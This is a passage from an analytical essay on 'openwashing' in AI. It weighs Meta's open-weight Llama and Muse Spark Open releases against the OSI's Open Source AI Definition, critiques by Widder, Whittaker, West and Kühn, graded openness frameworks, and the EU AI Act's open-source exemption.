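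These projects weaken one possible defence of Meta, that a capable model can't be fully open. But they don't show that Meta could have published what it had. Llama 4's training data included licensed material, which Meta may have had no right to pass on, and people's conversations with a chatbot, which it could hardly have published without violating their privacy. To release a fully open Llama 4, Meta would have had to train it on different data, which might have made the model worse.

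Greater openness does not bring more users either. Smith and colleagues observe that academic and nonprofit models typically get less attention and use than those of large companies. Most developers seem to care more about how well a model works than about whether they can inspect its data, so a company loses little by withholding the data.

### Does openness spread power?

The licence dispute concerns what people may do with a finished model, but David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West asked who can make one. Widder was a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, Whittaker worked at the Signal Foundation, the organisation behind the Signal messaging app, and West worked at the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry. They had noticed that the companies lobbying hardest to exempt open source AI from regulation were often the ones that open AI was supposed to threaten.

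Critics argue that "open" has no stable meaning in AI. People mix ideas from open source software and open science, and apply the word to very different products. Some "open" systems offer little more than an API, through which customers send requests to a model on the company's computers. Others include the code, the data and full documentation under an approved licence.

Widder and colleagues next set out what the most open systems can offer. Transparency means outsiders can examine the code, documentation and data. Reusability means they are able and legally permitted to reuse this material. Extensibility means they can build on a finished model, for instance by fine-tuning it. The researchers accept that these are real benefits and make some kinds of auditing possible. But they argue that transparency achieves less in AI than in ordinary software, because even with complete code and documentation,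 no one can predict exactly how a model will behave in a given situation.

The third premise is that a few companies control the resources for building large models and running them for many users. The paper's evidence covers several of these resources:

- **Computing power.** Training is expensive, and serving a popular model can cost more. By what the paper calls an "armchair estimate", running ChatGPT used more computing power each week than training GPT-4 had. Most training also depended on CUDA, proprietary software that works only with Nvidia's chips.
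- **Data and labour.** A public collection such as the Pile is only a starting point. The makers of BLOOM, a large open model, combined 498 datasets and filtered out spam and other noise by hand. Companies that label data for AI developers run closed platforms and pay their workers little.
- **Development tools.** The two main toolkits, PyTorch and TensorFlow, are open source, but they came from Meta and Google. Each company benefits when researchers build models that fit easily into its own systems.

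The paper concludes from this that openness alone can't spread power over AI. Full openness is "necessary" for a level playing field but not "sufficient". Companies can gain from it, because outside contributors improve their tools for free and learn to work in the way that suits the companies. The paper argues against optimists such as Bruce Schneier and Jim Waldo, who had written that small open models were bringing an "era of LLM democratization".

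The inference is sound if the third premise holds. Some of the evidence for that premise is out of date, so it is weaker than it was in 2023 for using models, though still strong for building them. Meta says that Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, runs on two Apple desktop computers, so an individual or a small firm can now use a very large model without renting a data centre. There are also more serious competitors, including the Chinese open models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, which beat Muse Spark Open on a coding test in Meta's own results, as Riley noted. But a pair of desktops can't serve millions of customers, and training a model of that size from scratch remains beyond almost everyone.

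Even if the whole argument is right, it does not prove openwashing. A developer could publish every part of a model under an approved licence and describe it accurately without changing the distribution of power. The charge applies only when someone claims that openness does more than it can. Meta came close when it announced Muse Spark Open, saying it was sharing its work "because we want everyone to have access to the best models". Constantin reported that Meta had launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, three days earlier and kept it closed.

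### The *Nature* article and Llama 3

Widder, Whittaker and West followed the paper with *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature* in November 2024. It again examined models, data, labour, development tools and computing power, and kept the same three benefits of openness. Its abstract places more weight on the fight over policy, in which some powerful actors present open AI as good for innovation and democracy while others present it as a danger to safety. It is also firmer about the effects. In 2023 they warned that open AI "could serve to further concentrate" the power of large companies, but in 2024 they wrote that people frequently use the rhetoric of openness in ways that make the concentration worse.

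Their use of "openwashing" changed as well. The 2023 paper reported that "many question" whether the most limited systems deserved to be called open or were examples of openwashing. It discussed doubtful cases such as Llama 2 because misleading claims also influence policymakers, but said that including them was not an endorsement. The *Nature* paper made the accusation itself, giving Llama 3 as an example, and argued that a system is better understood as closed when it offers little beyond an API or a download with restrictive terms.

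Their own three benefits suggest that "closed" is too strong for Llama 3. It offers little transparency about its data, and its licence limits reuse. But developers can extend it and run it on their own machines, where, according to Meta, the company has no access to what they type or what the model produces. A customer who reaches a model only through an API has neither advantage. The label "closed" hides this difference, which matters to a hospital or a law firm with confidential files. Llama 3 was a restricted open-weight model, and calling it open source was false.

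The 2026 paper by Smith and many co-authors, including Widder, places openness on a spectrum but uses "open-washing" in two ways. One is marketing a system as open while withholding parts that people need to examine or reuse it, which describes Llama well. The other is gaining a good reputation from what a company releases without making its work reproducible, becoming more accountable or redistributing power, which resembles the complaint about selective disclosure in open government. A developer can improve reproducibility and accountability, but redistributing power is largely beyond its control. EleutherAI published GPT-Neo's weights and training data under generous terms but still depended on backers who gave it access to Amazon's computers.

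## What openness should require

GPT-Neo came with its weights, its training data and an approved licence, but its makers still relied on a large company's computers. Whether this makes the model less open depends on what openness should require. People have judged openness by the rights a licence grants, by the parts a developer releases, by a model's place on a scale, and by who holds control.

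### Rights in the thing released

Under the licence standard, something is open if everyone who receives it may use, study, change and share it. This standard is valuable because people who disagree about other things can apply it and get the same answer. OpenForum Europe, a think tank in Brussels, argues that "is it open source?" has always been a yes-or-no question and that blurring it would disrupt open innovation. A programmer who finds a stranger's code can look up the licence and, if it is open, start work. If the licence were only mostly open, she would first have to check whether it allowed what she wanted to do.

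Permission to change something is of little use without the means to do it. Even for software, the Open Source Definition therefore requires source code as well as legal rights, and the code must be in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". An approved licence on a file of weights lets people use, change and share that file. But it doesn't help them find out why the model gives less accurate answers about one disease than another if the answer lies in data that the developer didn't release.

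### What people need to study and rebuild a model

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) set out to decide what the preferred form is for AI, and released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) in October 2024. The Open Source Initiative requires that anyone be free to do four things with the system:

- use it for any purpose without asking permission
- study how it works and inspect its components
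- modify it for any purpose, including to change its output
- share it, modified or not, for any purpose

To make these freedoms usable, a developer must release the weights and the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data. The rule for the data is looser, requiring "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". The same rules apply to anything called "open source weights", so a company can't avoid them by calling only the weights open source. "Open-weight", the term Meta now uses, is a weaker claim.

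The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes.

| Class of training data | What outsiders can do with it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Copy, change and reshare it | Share it |
| Public | Inspect it for as long as it stays available | Say where to find it |
| Obtainable | Get it from a third party, perhaps for a fee | Say where to get it |
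| Unshareable | Nothing, as with private medical records | Describe it in detail |

The duty to share open data is explicit in these answers but not in the definition, which requires a list of the publicly available data and where to obtain it. A developer that published the list without the files could argue that it had complied.

Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, rejected the whole approach. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, Kühn (2024) objected that the public could not reproduce a system without its training sets. He blamed the OSI for refusing to publish a definition that "no existing AI system could currently meet", and said this refusal had given more weight to those who stood to profit from the label. Yet a stricter rule would not have excluded every existing system, because the OSI's volunteers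 had tested OLMo, whose maker, the Allen Institute for AI, had published the training data.

On the OSI's forum, another critic attacked a comparison between training data and the proprietary system libraries that some free programs rely on. *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data* points out that people can run the text editor Emacs on Apple's closed operating system and still verify what Emacs does. Training data is different because it shapes the model's output.

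The OSI replied that training data is not a model's source code. People wrote the Linux kernel line by line, and others can read that code and reliably rebuild the program from it. A language model acquires its abilities in training, and even its creators struggle to repeat the process exactly. The volunteer groups that helped draft the definition concluded that the code for training and data processing was more important for modifying a system than the data.

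The OSI also had a practical reason not to require all the data. It wanted open source AI to exist in medicine and other fields where developers can't legally pass on the data, and it feared that such a requirement would confine open source AI to a "tiny" niche. An article from All Things Open gives the further example of European copyright exceptions for text and data mining, which allow developers to train on protected works but not to redistribute them. Under the OSI's rule, a hospital could read a detailed description of another hospital's records, assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients, and train a similar system.

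This reply is convincing about modification, since people regularly fine-tune models without seeing the original data. It is less convincing about study, which is also one of the four freedoms, and the OSI itself accepts that training data is important for studying these systems. Outsiders also have to trust the developer's description of hidden data. If a developer says it removed a well-known test's questions from the training data, nobody else can check. The niche's size is a reason to want a broader category, but it doesn't settle what that category should be called.

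Still, a developer that follows the OSAID but withholds patient records is hardly openwashing. It has to disclose that the records exist, where they came from and how it selected them, so users know what they are missing. The critics have a good case that "open source" should mean more, but a dispute over the definition isn't evidence that the developer deceived anyone.

Kühn considered freely licensed, public training sets the ideal, but he didn't yet know whether they were the only way to respect users' rights, and he expected a good answer to take at least a decade. He wanted the OSI to reissue its text as "recommendations" and planned to stand for its board on that platform. He also asked where the novelists, painters and musicians had been during the drafting. Their interests complicate his case, because a novelist who resents a company for training on her books is unlikely to be happier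 if it has to publish them. Only a training set of freely licensed works would satisfy both her and Kühn.

The OSI said it had to move quickly because companies were taking over the term. Kühn answered that the OSI couldn't stop them without a trademark. The OSI also hadn't needed a new definition to object to Llama, whose licence broke the old one. But the old definition didn't make clear whether a model was open source if a company released only its weights under an acceptable licence. If the OSI had waited ten years, marketing departments would have decided that in the meantime.

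One compromise was to require the datasets but accept, at least for a transitional period, data that people can access without full rights to reuse it. *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI* compares this to Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux that keeps fully free software in its main repository and other material in separate sections. After years of resisting proprietary firmware, Debian allowed it into its installer in 2022. Two tiers would let users see at once whether they could have the data, although developers in the lower tier would no doubt not mention this in their advertising.

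The OSI's volunteers found that five models or model families passed: Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required parts, had incompatible terms, or both. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. But the OSI says these results are not certifications and that it will review only legal documents, not individual systems. That is enough for software, because a buyer can look up the licence, but with AI someone else still has to judge whether the data information is detailed enough.

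The OSAID also seems unlikely to have settled the meaning of the term. *OSI AI* (2024) observes that the OSI called its text the industry's "first" such definition, which implies that others will follow. It adds that the public dispute over training data had already ruled out a consensus. Thorne's question about who may define "open" is therefore still unanswered for AI. Smith and colleagues treat the OSAID as an influential reference point but say there is no single agreed definition.

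### Degrees of openness

Some critics think it is a mistake to look for a single verdict on openness. In ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*, Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, said the OSI took a "one size fits all" approach when it should have helped define a spectrum. Finley said much the same about cloud software in 2011.

*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) makes the fullest argument for this view. It divides AI into eight components: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), operational control and records, the applications built on the model, and the people involved. Each can be more or less open, and different parties may control different components. Opening one can serve one goal and damage another. For example, investigators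 found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open training dataset. They could search it because it was open, but so could anyone else who downloaded it.

Nobel and colleagues are mainly concerned about policy. If lawmakers believe that AI is either open or closed, they may think their only options are to ban open models or leave them unregulated. Nobel and colleagues cite a California bill, vetoed in 2024, that would have imposed safety duties that developers of the most advanced open-weight models could not meet, because nobody can recall or patch downloaded copies. Lawmakers who consider a model's components separately have more choices, such as requiring records of testing without regulating the weights.

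The graded view describes AI better than the binary one. A buyer can't learn from a single word that DeepSeek released R1's weights and methods but not its data. But if openness is graded, almost no use of the bare word "open" would count as misuse, because every product has a place on the scale. A company that publishes a short description of its model could claim to be a little open.

However, a scale can have thresholds. Salt content is a matter of degree, yet European food law sets the amount above which a manufacturer may not print "low salt" on the packet. The Model Openness Framework similarly sorts AI models into three classes according to which parts the developer has released. Smith and colleagues report that in January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 was in Class III, the lowest, which is called "Open Model". If DeepSeek had claimed Class I, which requires releasing the training data, the claim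 would have been false.

Claims about single components can be false too. A model doesn't have "open weights" if nobody can download them, or "open data" if the data is secret, even if everything else is open. "Open source" has had a threshold since 1998, and a company isn't entitled to move it because openness is a spectrum. The spectrum does weaken the word "open" when it is used alone, so anyone who objects to that use has to show what buyers would have taken the word to mean.

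Robert Farrow of the Open University came to a graded view of openness through education, where "open" may refer to a licence, free enrolment or the lack of entry requirements. In *Open education and critical pedagogy* (2017), he preferred to speak of multiple forms of openness rather than make a licence the test. He argued that openness is closely tied to freedom, so telling commercial providers which licences they must adopt goes against the spirit of openness. But critics of Pearson's OpenClass objected to its name, and Pearson was always free to choose its own licence.

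### Who controls development, and who benefits

Other critics judge the organisation behind the product. Under the process standard, a project is open if outsiders can take part in its development and have some say in its direction. Under the power standard, openness must also change who benefits.

Dirk Riehle, a professor who studies the business of open source, rejects the charge of openwashing when it is based on how software is developed or who owns it. In *What is “openwashing” (in software)?*, he describes the charge as a weapon of people who think a community should develop and own open source software. They use it against companies that tightly control development, accept contributions only from people who hand over their copyright, and remain the sole owner. Riehle answers that the accepted definition of open source doesn't cover the development process, so a company that publishes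 its code under an approved licence and calls it open source is telling the truth.

He also thinks the shaming does harm. Sole ownership lets a company repay its investors by deciding what to charge for and keeping competitors away. If critics make that model disreputable, venture capitalists will finance software companies in other ways, and those companies will produce fewer innovative open source programs. The shaming also helps the large cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which want vendors to keep giving them new versions for free.

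Riehle is right about the label, but his account of the openwashing charge is too narrow, because the complaints about Llama and Microsoft's research data concerned licences, not communities. He also gives no figures for the investment that shaming has driven away.

Users also have a practical reason to care about who owns the copyright. A company that holds all of it can publish its next version under a closed licence, as Coté had seen vendors do when a competitor made money from their code. Users can't judge from the current licence how likely this is. If it happens, they may keep the old version, but they have to maintain it themselves or find someone who will.

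Critics of concentrated power can add that even an accurate label may distract from what matters. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on open education, Tamang and Donovan (2014) call Google's Chrome browser "technically open source software" that exists to give Google an edge over its competitors. Strictly, the open source project is Chromium, from which Google builds Chrome and distributes it under its own terms. But their point still holds, because developers can read and copy Chromium's code while Google keeps the popular browser and its commercial advantage.

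It is still accurate to call Chromium open source. Participants at a workshop run by Smith and colleagues disagreed over whether openness was an end or a means, and whether it was enough without good governance. If openness is a means of spreading power, a product can fail to spread power and still be open.

The power standard can conflict with the licence standard. An approved licence must let Amazon and a student use the software on the same terms, so Llama's user threshold breaks the Open Source Definition. But someone who only wanted to weaken the largest companies other than Meta might welcome that threshold.

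### Morozov's complaint

In "Open and Closed", a New York Times opinion piece from March 2013, Evgeny Morozov, who writes about technology and politics, used "openwashing" to mean reading openness into places where it doesn't exist. But Tamang and Donovan report that he also argued the idea only helps people question whether an initiative is authentic, and does little to help them decide what openness should mean.

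Morozov considered the word "open" a large part of the problem. *Open Dissent* (Young, 2013), a post on a university library's blog, quotes him describing openness as "a dangerously vague term, with lots of sex appeal but barely any analytical content". Morozov thought people had carried the word from open source software into fields with different problems, and he wanted them to distinguish the many types of "open".

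Young agreed that there was some truth in this but found it odd that Morozov wanted free online university courses to let users reuse, remix and repurpose the material. That is the open licensing movement's own standard, so Morozov was complaining that the courses weren't open enough.

Morozov's objection holds against anyone who calls something openwashing without naming a standard, because the reader learns only that the speaker expected more. The objection is much weaker against Villum, who stated his legal and technical conditions before he applied them to Google Maps, and against the OSI, which cited two numbered criteria against Llama. It applies more strongly to Thorne's complaint about Berlin's slogan, because she never established what a city must do to be open.

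### The exemption in European law

In the European Union, the definition of an open source model now has legal consequences. The AI Act, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, exempts some providers of general-purpose models from certain duties. To qualify, a provider must release its model under a free and open-source licence and publish the weights and information about architecture and usage. It then needn't prepare technical documentation for regulators or for firms that build on the model, and if it is outside the EU, it needn't appoint a representative there. All providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training content. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

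The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) don't count a licence as open source if it bans commercial use, sets a user threshold like Llama's or requires payment for use above a certain scale. But they accept proportionate safety restrictions, which the Open Source Definition forbids, and don't require providers to release the training code or data. A model could therefore be open source under the Act and fail both of the OSI's definitions.

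The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines aren't binding but that the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, though providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 did not postpone these duties, as the law firm Steptoe notes. A company that wrongly relies on the exemption can now be fined for failing to produce the documents.
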